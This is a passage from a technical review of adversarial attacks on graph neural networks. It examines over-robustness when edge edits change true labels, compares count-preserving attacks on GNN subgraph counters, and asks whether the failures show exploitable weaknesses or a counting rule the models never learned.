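A model that kept every correct prediction after three added edges would get a perfect robustness score on a conventional test. At $K = 1$, however, it would be wrong on about 47% of the altered graphs, because the added edges changed their true labels.

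The block-model test by Yuan and colleagues used $K = 0.5$. In an extreme case, an existing attack called Meta-Self lowered a GCN's measured accuracy by 7.1 percentage points but changed the true label, as defined by the Bayes classifier, for 11.4% of all nodes.

### Measuring over-robustness

To find out how much of a model's robustness extends past the point where the label changes, Gosch and colleagues count the edits it withstands at each node. They divide this number by the node's degree and average over the test nodes. Call the result $R(f)$. A second average, $R(f,g)$, counts only edits that the model withstands while the true label stays the same. Their measure of over-robustness is

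$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}.$$

Suppose two nodes have four links each, the budget is four edits, and the model never changes its prediction. Then $R(f) = 1$. Suppose also that the third edit changes the first node's true label, while the second node's true label never changes. Only two edits then count for the first node and all four for the second, so $R(f,g) = (2/4 + 4/4)/2 = 0.75$, and 25% of the measured robustness is over-robustness.

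The next table gives results at $K = 0.5$ with a budget equal to each node's degree. The weak attack adds links to similar-looking nodes of the other class.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Over-robustness, weak attack | Over-robustness, Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that ignores links | 57.2% | 35.6% | 26.4% |
| GCN | 71.5% | 30.3% | 11.4% |
| GCN with label propagation | 86.1% | 20.9% | 3.6% |
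| Network that ignores links, with label propagation | 88.8% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Label propagation alone | 89.2% | 13.7% | 5.4% |

The network that ignores links never changes its prediction under an edge attack, so its 35.6% is the most over-robustness that the weak attack can reveal. The GCN comes close to this maximum because it uses its neighbours' features but not their labels, and the weak attack adds neighbours whose features look like those of the target node's own class.

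Label propagation supplies the missing information by spreading known labels along the links. Each node has a score for each class. Known labels provide the starting scores where they exist, and the GCN's predicted probabilities fill in the rest. In every round, a node's scores become a mixture of its neighbours' scores and its own starting scores:

$$F^{(t)} = \alpha D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2} F^{(t-1)} + (1-\alpha)Y.$$

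Here $Y$ holds the starting scores, $F^{(t)}$ the scores after $t$ rounds, and $D$ the nodes' degrees, which stop well-connected nodes from dominating. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the neighbours count. After the last round, each node gets the class with the highest score. This step works on a trained GCN without retraining.

At $K = 0.5$, label propagation makes the GCN less over-robust and much more accurate. The accuracy gain disappears when features are informative. At $K = 3$, accuracy falls from 94.0% to 93.2%, while over-robustness under the weak attack falls from 5.2% to 3.7%.

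Label propagation helps only if the new links are real evidence about the node, as they are when an account has been hijacked. If a criminal befriends people with good credit, label propagation could make the model easier to fool, because it gives those friends' labels more influence.

### What strong attacks still reveal

Budgets can still be useful for testing, because the same perturbation sets also contain true adversarial examples. Gosch and colleagues found both kinds of failure in their block-model graphs. Label changes therefore do not account for all the evidence that GNNs are fragile.

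Measured over-robustness also depends on the attack. Linking a node to any member of the other class has the same effect on its true label, but some of these links affect the model's prediction much more than others. A strong attack picks those links, so the prediction tends to flip before the attack goes far past the point where the true label changes. Under Nettack, the GCN's over-robustness fell to 6.0% at $K = 1$ and 0.8% at $K = 2$. An attack using the tested GCN's own gradients gave 3.9% and 0.6%.

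Under these two attacks, conventional robustness ranked models in nearly the same order as a measure that counts only label-preserving edits. Some models changed places under Nettack, but only when their scores were close. This is encouraging for existing benchmarks, which can't check true labels but can use strong attacks.

When the attack is weak, counting only edits that keep the true label can reverse the robustness ranking. When the attacker added random links to the other class, the conventional measure ranked label propagation by itself as the least robust method, because it penalised the method for changing its answer when the true label changed. Counting only edits that kept the true label made it the most robust for $K$ up to 0.5. Even SGA, an attack only slightly weaker than Nettack, produced some different rankings, so the conventional ranking is reliable only when the attack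 is very strong.

Agreement on rankings doesn't make the scores correct or guarantee that a new defence improves the right kind of robustness. A defence that stopped Nettack completely by ignoring links would have an over-robustness of 26.4% at $K = 0.5$.

Gosch and colleagues also tested Nettack's degree-distribution check on their synthetic graphs with power-law degrees. Turning the check on barely changed the measured over-robustness.

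### Suggestive evidence from Cora-ML

For real networks, Gosch and colleagues could measure only when the prediction changed, not when the true label did. They took papers in Cora-ML that a GCN classified correctly and linked each one to similar-looking papers from a single other class until the prediction changed, up to a limit of 128 links.

Most predictions in the network stayed the same after several times as many link changes as the paper had links. For papers with one original link, the median prediction stayed the same after more than ten changes. In the block model at $K = 1.5$, by contrast, the true label changed for 49.1% of nodes when the number of edits equaled the node's degree.

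This suggests over-robustness but does not prove it, because a paper's words may reveal its subject so clearly that ten misleading links should not matter. This happens in the block model at $K = 5$, where the average node needs about 11 new links to reach a tie. Cora-ML also has seven subjects, compared with the block model's two classes, and its labelling rule is unknown. Gosch and colleagues conjecture over-robustness only for the most robust quarter of predictions. They think the least robust quarter probably accounts for the GCN's known vulnerability to attacks.

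Adding label propagation reduced the highest robustness values on Cora-ML and lowered accuracy only from 87.1% to 86.7%. The same pattern appeared on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. But these accuracies were measured on unaltered papers, so we can't tell from them which model classifies altered papers correctly.

GCNs trained with only 20 labelled papers per class were less accurate than those trained with most of the labels, yet they withstood considerably more edits. Training a GCN on fewer labels doesn't make a paper's true subject harder to change, so at least one of the two sets of GCNs must have the wrong amount of robustness, although this comparison alone can't show which.

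### Is one edge a safe budget?

Dai and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by letting the attacker delete only one nearby edge. Besides Cora, they attacked GCNs on two other citation networks and on Finance, a network built from one day of e-commerce transactions. Its roughly 2.4 million nodes represent buyers, sellers and credit cards, and the GCN had to distinguish normal transactions from abnormal ones.

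| Network | Accuracy, no attack | After a random deletion | After the worst deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 71.6% | 67.6% | 62.5% |
| Cora | 81.0% | 78.5% | 70.7% |
| Pubmed | 79.9% | 79.0% | 71.8% |
| Finance | 88.7% | 87.4% | 85.2% |

The last column comes from an exhaustive search over the allowed deletions, so no attack with this budget could do better. A learned attack that used only the GCN's predicted labels came within about one percentage point of the exhaustive search on every network.

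Dai and colleagues did not allow a second deletion because it might change true labels, but judging by the block model, even one deletion can. In that model, deleting a link to a node's own class counts as much as adding one to the other class, and a single addition changed 9.1% of labels at $K = 1$. The worst single deletion lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora by a similar amount, 10.3 percentage points. A budget of one therefore doesn't rule out that the GCN was right to change those predictions, but the similar figures don't show that it was, because the affected nodes may not be the ones whose true labels would change.

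More recent one-edit attacks flip more predictions. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, the strongest evasion attack with a budget of one flipped 32.1% of a GCN's targeted predictions on Cora and 34.5% on Citeseer. Both rates are more than twice the highest one-edge label-change rate in the block model, 14.3%, which suggests that many of the flips are real errors. The comparison is rough because ten of the 50 targets in each run had the lowest degrees and another ten had the least confident correct predictions, and the true labels of such nodes may also be unusually easy to change.

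In the same benchmark, GNNGuard, a GNN with a built-in defence, changed at most 4.7% of its predictions on Citeseer under these evasion attacks. This suggests excellent robustness if the true labels stayed the same, but if one edit changed as many labels on Citeseer as in the block model at $K = 1$, some of the unchanged predictions would probably be outdated. The benchmark can't detect this because it scores every prediction against the original label.

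Some newer attacks target the evidence for the label. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) uses a language model to find the neighbour most closely related to a target node, deletes the link between them, and then adds a link to a node with a very different meaning. According to the paper, the deletion weakens the evidence for the target's original label. If related nodes usually share a class, these two kinds of edit are also the most efficient at changing the Bayes classifier's prediction.

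### What data would settle the question

Researchers have checked label preservation on synthetic graphs, but apparently not yet on a real citation or social network. A direct test would need a network whose links change over time, with labels for the same nodes before and after. Social media accounts that change hands might provide this data. Researchers would have to determine who controlled each account without using its links, because otherwise the labels would partly depend on the links. They could then calculate how often the label changed after one, two or three link changes.

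Such data would still measure ordinary changes, not ones an attacker selected. To estimate the risk under attack, researchers would need enough cases to pick out those that resemble an attacker's edits, such as several new links to one other group.

Chemistry has data on whether small edits preserve the true label, because laboratories can measure both the original molecule and the altered one. *GraphCliff* (2025) uses MoleculeACE, a benchmark that includes pairs of very similar molecules whose measured binding strength to a biological target differs at least tenfold. Some pairs differ by only one atom or bond, so a tiny edit to a real graph can change its true label a lot.

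One pair in the study shows how a model can miss such a change. The true value for the test molecule was −0.61, but a very similar molecule in the training data had a value of about −2.10. Chemprop, an established GNN, gave the two molecules almost identical internal vectors and predicted −1.29 for the test molecule. GraphCliff, which preserves more local detail, predicted −0.59.

The benchmark selects these pairs for their large differences in binding strength, so they can't show how often small edits change the answer. A fair estimate would use every measured pair that differs by one edit, including those with nearly equal binding strengths. The molecular equivalent of the block model's 9.1% would be the share of those pairs whose true values differ by more than a chosen tolerance, which should be larger than the measurement error.

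## Does it matter whether the true count may change?

Counting patterns in a graph avoids the problem of missing labels, because a program can compute the exact count for any changed graph. Campi and colleagues used these exact counts to attack the same models under three rules, one that lets the true count change and two that keep it fixed. Their study is a short workshop paper from 2023, revised in July 2024, but it appears to be the only direct comparison of these rules on one task.

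### Three nested perturbation sets

As before, $C(G)$ is the true count of a pattern in the clean graph $G$, and $\Delta$ is the budget. The three perturbation sets are:

- $\mathcal{P}_\Delta(G)$, every graph that differs from $G$ by at most $\Delta$ added or deleted edges
- $\mathcal{P}^c_\Delta(G)$, the count-preserving set, which keeps only the graphs in $\mathcal{P}_\Delta(G)$ with $C(\tilde G) = C(G)$
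- $\mathcal{P}^s_\Delta(G)$, the subgraph-preserving set, which keeps only the graphs in $\mathcal{P}_\Delta(G)$ that contain the very same copies of the pattern as $G$

A graph with the same copies has the same count, so each set contains the next:

$$\mathcal{P}^s_\Delta(G) \subseteq \mathcal{P}^c_\Delta(G) \subseteq \mathcal{P}_\Delta(G).$$

In the two smaller sets, the new count equals the old one, so comparing the prediction with either gives the same error.

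An edit to a graph can preserve the count of a substructure while changing which copies are present. For example, a triangle on nodes 1, 2 and 3 with a fourth node attached to node 3 has two induced 2-paths (sets of three nodes with exactly two edges between them), one on nodes 1, 3, 4 and one on nodes 2, 3, 4. Deleting the edge 2–3 destroys the second but turns the triangle into a new 2-path, so the count is still two.

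Adding an edge to a graph can only create triangles, and deleting an edge can only destroy them. A single edit that leaves the triangle count unchanged therefore leaves every original triangle in place.

How much the rules restrict an attacker depends on the pattern being counted. A four-node ring allows six single edits: deleting one of the four edges or adding one of the two diagonals. Only the deletions preserve the triangle count. All six edits destroy the induced 4-cycle, so no single edit preserves the count of that pattern.

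### Recounting only near the changed edge

An attack may try thousands of edits and needs the true count after each one, but recounting the whole graph every time would be slow. Campi and colleagues avoid this with a rule based on the pattern's diameter $d$, the largest shortest-path distance between any two of its nodes. The diameter is 1 for a triangle and 2 for a 4-cycle or a chordal cycle.

Suppose an attacker adds or deletes the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$.

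1. A group of nodes that doesn't include both $i$ and $j$ has the same edges as before. Only copies that include both nodes can appear or disappear.
2. Within such a copy, every node is at most $d$ steps from $i$.
3. Those steps also exist in the full graph, so the whole copy lies among the nodes within $d$ steps of $i$.

It is therefore enough to recount the pattern among these nearby nodes. Let $G_S$ be the part of the clean graph on these nodes and $\tilde G_S$ the same part after the edit. Then

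$$C(\tilde G) = C(G) + C(\tilde G_S) - C(G_S).$$

The program measures the $d$ steps in the graph that contains the edge $i$–$j$, which is the clean graph for a deletion and the changed graph for an addition. Removing an edge never brings nodes closer together, so this choice covers the copies in both versions.

Suppose we delete the edge 3–4 from the four-node ring. For triangles, the program checks the nodes within one step of node 3, which are nodes 2, 3 and 4. They contain no triangle before or after the deletion, so the new count is $0 + 0 - 0 = 0$. For induced 4-cycles, it checks the nodes within two steps, which are all four nodes, so the new count is $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. Checking only one step out would have missed node 1 and therefore the cycle.

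Recounting only the nearby nodes saves computation in larger graphs. Suppose the ring is part of a network with 40 induced 4-cycles and connects to the rest only through a long chain that starts at node 3. An attacker adds the diagonal 1–3. Only five nodes then lie within two steps of node 1: the ring and the first node of the chain. They contain one induced 4-cycle before the edit and none after, so the new total is $40 + 0 - 1 = 39$, and the rest of the network doesn't need to be recounted, however large it is.

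An existing exact algorithm does the counting. For triangles, it adds up the number of neighbours that the two ends of each edge share, then divides the total by three because it counts every triangle once for each of its edges. In the ring with a diagonal, each outer edge contributes one shared neighbour and the diagonal contributes two, so the count is $6/3 = 2$. The algorithm also lists the nodes in each copy, which the program needs to check that an edit is subgraph-preserving.

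### Greedy search and beam search

The attack searches for the graph with the largest error $|f(\tilde G) - C(\tilde G)|$. This fits the definition of an adversarial example for counts, because for a given clean graph, a larger error can only make the attack more likely to succeed.

There are too many combinations of edits to check them all. A graph with 30 nodes has 435 pairs of nodes, and there are more than 500 trillion ways to choose seven of them. Greedy search tries the available single edits, keeps the one that gives the largest error, and repeats from the resulting graph until the budget runs out. For the two smaller sets, it first discards every edit that changes the count or the copies.

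Greedy search can miss the best pair of edits, because the best single edit may not belong to that pair. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several graphs at each step, ten in this study. It tries edits to all ten and keeps the ten best results, so an edit that looks mediocre at first can still be combined with another. To save time, either search can try a random sample of edits, favouring edges whose ends have many neighbours.

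### PPGN and I²-GNN

Counting triangles doesn't require a neural network. Najafi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *BEACON*, a benchmark for counting methods, that decades of work have produced efficient algorithms. GNN researchers care about counting because the same ability helps with other tasks, such as predicting the properties of molecules, and because counts have exact answers, which makes counting a good test of what a network has learned.

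Ordinary message-passing networks fail this test even without an attack. Campi and colleagues trained one, called GIN, on the same data as the models they attacked. Its average error was 2.6 triangles, 6.3 induced 4-cycles and 4.4 chordal cycles, more than ten times PPGN's error on each pattern. GIN's rounded answer would rarely be right on a clean graph, so an attack would have few correct answers to change.

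Theorists compare GNNs with the Weisfeiler–Leman (WL) tests, a series of increasingly powerful procedures for telling graphs apart. The simplest, 1-WL, repeatedly relabels each node based on its neighbours' labels. Message-passing networks cannot tell two graphs apart if 1-WL cannot. According to *Studying and Improving Graph Neural Network-based Motif Estimation* (2025), models as powerful as 3-WL can count induced copies of all patterns with up to three nodes.

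PPGN matches the 3-WL test in its ability to tell graphs apart. It stores information about every pair of nodes in tables, which it multiplies as matrices. This suits triangle counting, because squaring the adjacency matrix gives the number of neighbours that each pair of nodes shares, and the exact algorithm adds up these numbers.

I²-GNN splits the graph into overlapping subgraphs and runs a message-passing network on each. It marks a central node and one of that node's neighbours in every subgraph, so that the network can distinguish them from the other nodes. *Studying and Improving Graph Neural Network-based Motif Estimation* explains that models that mark only the central node are at most as powerful as 3-WL. Marking two nodes lets I²-GNN, in theory, count any four-node pattern.

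Following Chen and colleagues, Campi and colleagues say that a family of networks can count a pattern in theory if, for any two graphs with different counts, some network in the family gives them different outputs. Training may still not find a network that counts correctly. I²-GNN's failures on any of the three patterns reveal a gap between theory and practice, but PPGN's failures do so only on triangles, because its theoretical guarantee covers only patterns with up to three nodes.

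### How the experiment worked

Campi and colleagues generated 5,000 random graphs, each with 30 nodes in three communities. Two nodes in the same community had a 20%, 30% or 40% chance of sharing an edge, depending on the community, and nodes in different communities had a 10% chance. They used 30% of the graphs for training, 20% for validation and 50% for testing. If the communities were equal in size, the average graph had about 70 edges and 21 triangles.

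They trained each architecture five times from different random starting weights. They attacked each trained model on 100 test graphs for which its rounded count was right, giving 500 attacks per setting. The budgets were 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of the average number of edges, or roughly 1, 4, 7 and 18 edits. With the margin set at $\delta = 1$, an attack succeeded if the rounded count became wrong and the error more than doubled.

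They also ran a transfer test, in which they took the graphs that an attack built against one trained model and tried them on the other four models with the same architecture. This shows whether a failure is specific to one set of weights or common to models of that kind.

### Success rates under the three rules

Campi and colleagues reduced each curve of success rate against budget to a single score, the area under the curve divided by the area for an attack that always succeeds. A score of 1 means every attack worked, even at the 1% budget, and 0 means none worked at any budget. The table gives this score for direct attacks, with the transfer score in brackets.

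| Model and pattern | Any edits | Count-preserving | Subgraph-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN, triangles | 0.18 (0.10) | 0.09 (0.05) | 0.09 (printed as 0.50) |
| PPGN, 4-cycles | 0.95 (0.87) | 0.92 (0.84) | 0.85 (0.58) |
| PPGN, chordal cycles | 0.95 (0.86) | 0.93 (0.73) | 0.90 (0.59) |
| I²-GNN, triangles | 0.20 (0.17) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| I²-GNN, 4-cycles | 0.88 (0.63) | 0.76 (0.40) | 0.66 (0.23) |
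| I²-GNN, chordal cycles | 0.72 (0.46) | 0.41 (0.097) | 0.38 (0.082) |

The transfer score of 0.50 for PPGN on triangles is almost certainly a misprint for 0.05. If 0.50 were correct, graphs built against one model would have fooled the others over five times as often as the model they were built for. A stronger reason for doubt is that the two restricted searches should give the same results, apart from any random sampling. The search applies its rule at every step, and for triangles a single edit that preserves the count also preserves the copies, so both searches had the same edits to choose from. Their direct scores do match, at 0.09, and the transfer score for the count-preserving search is 0.05.

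Requiring the count to stay the same greatly lowered I²-GNN's scores. On triangles, its score fell from 0.20 to zero, so every successful attack had changed the number of triangles. On chordal cycles, it fell from 0.72 to 0.41, and then to 0.38 when the copies also had to stay the same.

The rule hardly mattered for PPGN on four-node patterns. Its score on 4-cycles was 0.95, 0.92 and 0.85 under the three rules. PPGN is therefore easy to fool on these patterns whether or not an attack may change the true answer. It also did worse than I²-GNN on chordal cycles under all three rules, even though the margin $\delta$ probably protects it more.

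Transfer scores also differed between the two settings. When any edits were allowed, most of the 4-cycle graphs that fooled one PPGN model also fooled others. For I²-GNN on chordal cycles with a fixed count, the score fell from 0.41 for direct attacks to 0.097 for transfer. Most of those failures were specific to one trained model, so an attacker without access to it would gain much less.

### Small budgets and universal failures

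A single score can hide what happens at small budgets. If the area uses unscaled budget percentages, the range from 10% to 25% makes up more than 60% of the graph's width, so a model could have a fairly high score even if it was hard to fool with one or four edits.

Campi and colleagues collected the changed graphs that fooled all five trained models of an architecture. They ran a statistical test only when at least 25 of the 500 attacks had produced such a graph. The next table shows the smallest budget at which attacks reached this threshold.

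| Model and pattern | Any edits | Count-preserving |
|---|---|---|
| PPGN, triangles | 25% | 25% |
| PPGN, 4-cycles | 1% | 1% |
| PPGN, chordal cycles | 1% | 1% |
| I²-GNN, triangles | 10% | Never |
| I²-GNN, 4-cycles | 5% | 25% |
| I²-GNN, chordal cycles | 5% | 25% |

On four-node patterns, about one edit was enough to fool all five PPGN models in at least 5% of attacks, whether or not the count could change. Attacks on I²-GNN needed roughly four edits on these patterns when the count could change and up to 18 when it could not. Fixing the count has a much clearer effect on the number of edits for I²-GNN than on the 4-cycle scores of 0.88 and 0.76.

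### How the adversarial graphs differed from the clean ones

Campi and colleagues then compared the true counts in these universally fooling graphs with those in the clean graphs. At the 10% budget, the adversarial graphs had more extreme counts, and for some patterns the whole distribution shifted. They concluded that changing the true count is one way both architectures fail.

The evidence for this is much stronger for I²-GNN. At the 5% budget, its adversarial graphs already differed from the clean ones in their average number of 4-cycles and of chordal cycles, with p-values below 10⁻⁹. For PPGN, neither average differed significantly at the 1% or 5% budget, even though the attacks were working. This agrees with the main scores, where holding the count fixed protected I²-GNN far more than PPGN.

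A higher count can also make an attack succeed without making the model less accurate in relative terms. PPGN's average error on chordal cycles is about 1.7% of the true count, or 0.38 on a typical count of 22. If the attacker more than doubled the count and the relative error stayed the same, the error would rise to at least 0.76, so the rounded answer would be wrong and the attack would succeed. An attack that keeps the count fixed can't succeed this way, so PPGN's count-preserving score of 0.93 is better evidence of a fault than its unrestricted score of 0.95.

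The same explanation doesn't work for I²-GNN on triangles. Its relative error is about 0.04%, and at that rate a graph would need about 1,300 triangles for the error to reach 0.5. An average graph has about 88 edges after 18 additions, and a graph with 88 edges must have fewer than 400 triangles. I²-GNN's relative error must therefore have been much higher on the changed graphs.

For count-preserving attacks at the 25% budget, Campi and colleagues compared the number of edges instead and found that the adversarial graphs tended to have more. They suggest that these graphs seem to come from a different distribution. The extra edges may be due more to the available edits than to the models. For chordal cycles, an average of 244 of the 435 possible single edits preserve the count. Since an average graph has only about 70 edges to delete, at least 174 of these edits must be additions. An attacker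 who picked count-preserving edits at random would therefore probably end up with more edges too.

The two groups of graphs also seem to have differed before the attack. For PPGN on chordal cycles, the difference in edge numbers had a p-value of $p = 0.00005$ even at the 1% budget. One edit can move the average by at most one edge, while the number of edges typically varies by about seven from graph to graph. With at most 500 graphs in each group, a shift that small should not give a p-value much below 0.03. Perhaps the comparison group included clean graphs on which the attack had failed, and the graphs that were easy to fool already had unusual numbers of edges.

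### Is the comparison fair?

Campi and colleagues used greedy search when any edits were allowed and beam search, the better method, for the two restricted sets. Every count-preserving graph also belongs to the unrestricted set, so a perfect search would find at least as many successes in that set. Greedy search may have missed some, in which case the true effect of fixing the count is larger than the scores suggest.

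The search also had the opposite effect in another way, because it required every intermediate graph to keep the original count. By definition, a count-preserving attack only has to end with that count. Breaking one triangle and creating another elsewhere would be a valid two-edit attack, but the search could never find it because either edit alone changes the count. In the four-node ring, the search for a count-preserving attack on induced 4-cycles couldn't make a first edit, because any single edit changes the count.

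This restriction matters most for the result on triangles. I²-GNN's score of zero means that the search found no successful attack that left every triangle in place and created no new ones. It doesn't show that I²-GNN would withstand attacks that rearrange the triangles while keeping their number the same. The restriction doesn't exclude any subgraph-preserving attacks on triangles, because an attacker can make all the deletions first and then all the additions without any triangle appearing or disappearing along the way.

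A fairer comparison would use beam search for all three sets. For the count-preserving set, the search would let the count change temporarily and check the count only at the end, perhaps with a penalty to steer it back to its original value.

The sets also differ in size. The table shows how many of the 435 possible single edits each rule allowed on average.

| Pattern | Count-preserving edits | Subgraph-preserving edits |
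|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 205 | 205 |
| 4-cycle | 89 | 74 |
| Chordal cycle | 244 | 242 |

An attacker with fewer edits to choose from would do less damage even if the true count had no effect on the model. But the number of available edits alone can't explain the results for I²-GNN. Fixing the count left more than half of the single edits available for chordal cycles and only a fifth for 4-cycles, yet the score fell much further for chordal cycles, by 0.31 compared with 0.12. A good control would let the attacker choose from an equally large set of edits, picked at random whether or not they change the count.

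For two of the other patterns in the study, the smallest set of edits was almost empty. On average, a graph had 1.6 subgraph-preserving edits for the 3-star, a node with three neighbours that share no edges among themselves. The average for the 2-path was 0.02, so at least 98% of graphs had none. Low attack success rates for these patterns reflect the lack of allowed edits and don't show whether the models are robust.

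The results also come from one kind of small synthetic graph, and each model was trained on only 1,500 graphs. More training data might change the scores, as might adversarial training (training on attacked graphs), which Campi and colleagues name as a next step.

### Work since 2023

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison of the three sets. Related work has mostly looked at either the models' abilities or the attacks. *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman* (2024) compares families of GNNs by the small subgraphs they can count in theory. *Graph Representational Learning* (2025) tested trained networks on a synthetic cycle-counting task without an attacker. Moderately expressive models, particularly message-passing networks given cycle counts as an extra input, did best on new graphs, while more expressive models tended to overfit. *On the Relationship Between Robustness and Expressivity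 of Graph Neural Networks* (Kummer, Gansterer and Kriege, 2025) considers an attacker who flips bits in the model instead of editing the graph.

The closest follow-up is *Graph perturbation analysis for subgraph counting* by Xiao, Li and Mouratidis (2026). Their attacker adds $k$ edges to raise the true count of a pattern as much as possible. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, even to approximate within a constant factor.

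The problem is difficult partly because the effect of one edge can depend on others. Suppose nodes 2 and 3 share an edge and node 1 has no edges. Adding only 1–2 or only 1–3 creates no triangle, but adding both creates one. Xiao and colleagues therefore solve a simpler version of the problem that selects the top $k$ edges. They speed up the search by ruling out unpromising candidates, and use sampling to handle large graphs.

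In a case study, the edges chosen this way exposed weaknesses in state-of-the-art GNN counters much better than other ways of perturbing the graph did. A correct model would output the higher count, so this supports the finding that GNN counters fail when the true count rises. The case study can't show whether they also fail when the count stays fixed, because the method picks the edges that change the count most.

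## Do the failures show an exploitable weakness or a task never learned?

GNN counters can fail even when an attack leaves the true count unchanged, so at least some successful attacks expose real errors. On the security reading, the model has learned its task but has a weakness that an attacker can search for. Another possibility is that the model never learned the rule, only something that usually gives the same answers on graphs like those in its training data. The attack then finds graphs where the answers differ.

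The two readings predict different things:

| Test | Weak spot in a working model | Rule never learned |
|---|---|---|
| Try the attacked graphs on other trained models | Mostly harmless, if the weak spot comes from one set of weights | Often harmful, if training leads to the same shortcut each time |
| Use unattacked graphs of a different kind | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy falls with no attacker involved |
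| Train further on attacked graphs | Protects against similar attacks | Also improves accuracy on other unattacked graphs |

Transfer between models is the weakest of these tests. Two models can share a weakness because they had the same training data, and models from separate training runs can learn different wrong rules. I²-GNN's failures on chordal cycles with a fixed count rarely transferred, which is consistent with either an exploitable weakness or a task never learned. Results on other kinds of graph are more informative.

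### Counting connected components

Dai and colleagues ran an early experiment on a task whose correct answer can be computed. They generated 15,000 random graphs, 5,000 each with one, two or three connected components (separate pieces). A message-passing network called structure2vec classified each graph by its number of components. The attacker could change edges only if that number stayed the same.

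The table shows accuracy on 1,500 test graphs for networks with two and five rounds of message passing. The genetic search combines and mutates promising edge changes, guided by the network's confidence. The learned attack uses reinforcement learning and has access only to the predicted labels.

| Nodes per graph | Rounds | No attack | Random edits | Genetic search | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
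| 15–20 | 2 | 93.2% | 78.7% | 39.9% | 42.9% |
| 15–20 | 5 | 99.1% | 97.7% | 85.9% | 91.3% |
| 40–50 | 2 | 92.6% | 73.6% | 59.5% | 61.0% |
| 40–50 | 5 | 97.9% | 85.7% | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| 90–100 | 2 | 94.6% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 66.1% |
| 90–100 | 5 | 98.2% | 82.8% | 61.1% | 64.7% |

Guessing would give 33% accuracy. In many settings the two attacks cut accuracy to between 40% and 60%, and on the largest graphs to slightly more. The main exceptions are the deeper networks on small graphs. Without an attack, accuracy there was about 99% with either four or five rounds. Under attack, it was 65% to 70% with four rounds and 86% to 91% with five, probably because five rounds are enough for information to cross most of a small component. In graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, however, the fifth round made the network more vulnerable.

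Random edits that left every true answer unchanged also cut the two-round network's accuracy on the largest graphs from 94.6% to 74.5%. A network that had learned to count components would not lose a fifth of its accuracy this way, so these results favour the explanation that the network never learned the task.

The learned attack also worked on 150 new graphs without access to the network's predictions on them. For the five-round network on graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 44.7%. Dai and colleagues infer that the network makes consistent mistakes. In two of their examples, the attack joined nodes already four steps apart in the same component, and the network's answer was one too low, as if the edge had merged two components. In a third example, its answer was one too high, so a rule such as "more edges, fewer components" can't explain every error.

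This network could not have learned the full rule unless the nodes had distinguishing features, because message passing can't tell a six-node ring, which has one component, from two separate triangles, which have two. Its high accuracy without an attack must depend on patterns that usually correlate with the right answer in random graphs.

### Training on sparse graphs and testing on dense ones

Campi and colleagues tested the second prediction directly on PPGN and I²-GNN. They trained both architectures on random ten-node graphs in which each pair of nodes had a 30% chance of sharing an edge, then tested them on ten-node graphs in which that chance was 80%. For comparison, they trained other models on the denser graphs.

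Both architectures turn a graph into a vector, then use a few final layers to turn the vector into a count. Campi and colleagues also tried to repair the models by retraining only these final layers on dense graphs and keeping the rest fixed. This should have been enough if the vector already held the information needed to count.

The table gives the average error in the count over five training runs.

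| Model and pattern | Sparse training, sparse test | Sparse training, dense test | Final layers retrained, dense test | Dense training, dense test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN, triangles | 0.0058 | 2.98 | 0.059 | 0.0091 |
| PPGN, 4-cycles | 0.059 | 5.40 | 0.29 | 0.040 |
| PPGN, chordal cycles | 0.10 | 20.0 | 1.08 | 0.12 |
| I²-GNN, triangles | 0.0027 | 3.25 | 0.20 | 0.032 |
| I²-GNN, 4-cycles | 0.035 | 2.16 | 0.19 | 0.028 |
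| I²-GNN, chordal cycles | 0.020 | 6.75 | 1.56 | 0.30 |

PPGN's triangle error grew about 500-fold on the dense graphs, with no attacker choosing the edges. This is strong evidence that the models had not learned a counting rule that works on every graph. The failure is less complete than the ratio suggests, because a dense graph is expected to contain $120 \times 0.8^3 \approx 61$ triangles and a sparse one only $120 \times 0.3^3 \approx 3$. PPGN's error on the dense graphs averaged about 4% of the true count, so its answers still followed the number of triangles fairly closely. For induced 4-cycles, its error averaged more than 100% of the true count.

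Retraining the final layers removed about 98% of PPGN's extra triangle error. The remaining error averages 0.059, so at most 12% of its predictions can be off by half a triangle or more, and at least 88% must round to the right count. Most of the information PPGN needed to count triangles was therefore already in the vector. For chordal cycles, however, the average error is still above 1, so many rounded counts must be wrong.

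Campi and colleagues conclude that the final layers alone don't explain the failures. They describe the remaining errors as an order of magnitude larger than those from full training on dense graphs, but in the table they are five to nine times larger. Their conclusion is reasonable, but they also claim that the vectors fail to separate graphs as well as theory allows, which the experiment can't establish. Two graphs with different counts may have different vectors even if a few small layers have difficulty extracting the counts.

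### What training found and what the network can represent

A failed test on dense graphs shows that one set of weights miscounts, but the same architecture might count perfectly with others. PPGN does have weights that count triangles exactly using its matrix multiplication, since the number of triangles in any graph, sparse or dense, is the sum of the diagonal of $A^3$ divided by six. Training on sparse graphs didn't lead PPGN to this formula or an equivalent one.

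The same inference doesn't apply to PPGN's errors on four-node patterns or structure2vec's errors on components, because the architecture, as well as the training, may have caused them.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) separates the two causes more clearly. Its transformers receive an adjacency matrix and predict whether a path connects each pair of nodes. Two-layer models trained on random 20-node graphs predicted every pair correctly in almost all new random graphs, but in almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques (groups in which every pair of nodes shares an edge).

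The transformer had enough layers for the task. The researchers prove that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can solve it on any graph in which connected nodes are at most $3^L$ steps apart. For two layers, the limit is nine steps, the length of a ten-node chain. But the training data contained too many graphs beyond this limit, where the model could reduce its loss with a shortcut, which was to predict a connection whenever both nodes had many edges. When the researchers trained only on graphs within the limit, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the exact algorithm.

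### Attacks and extra training on neural solvers

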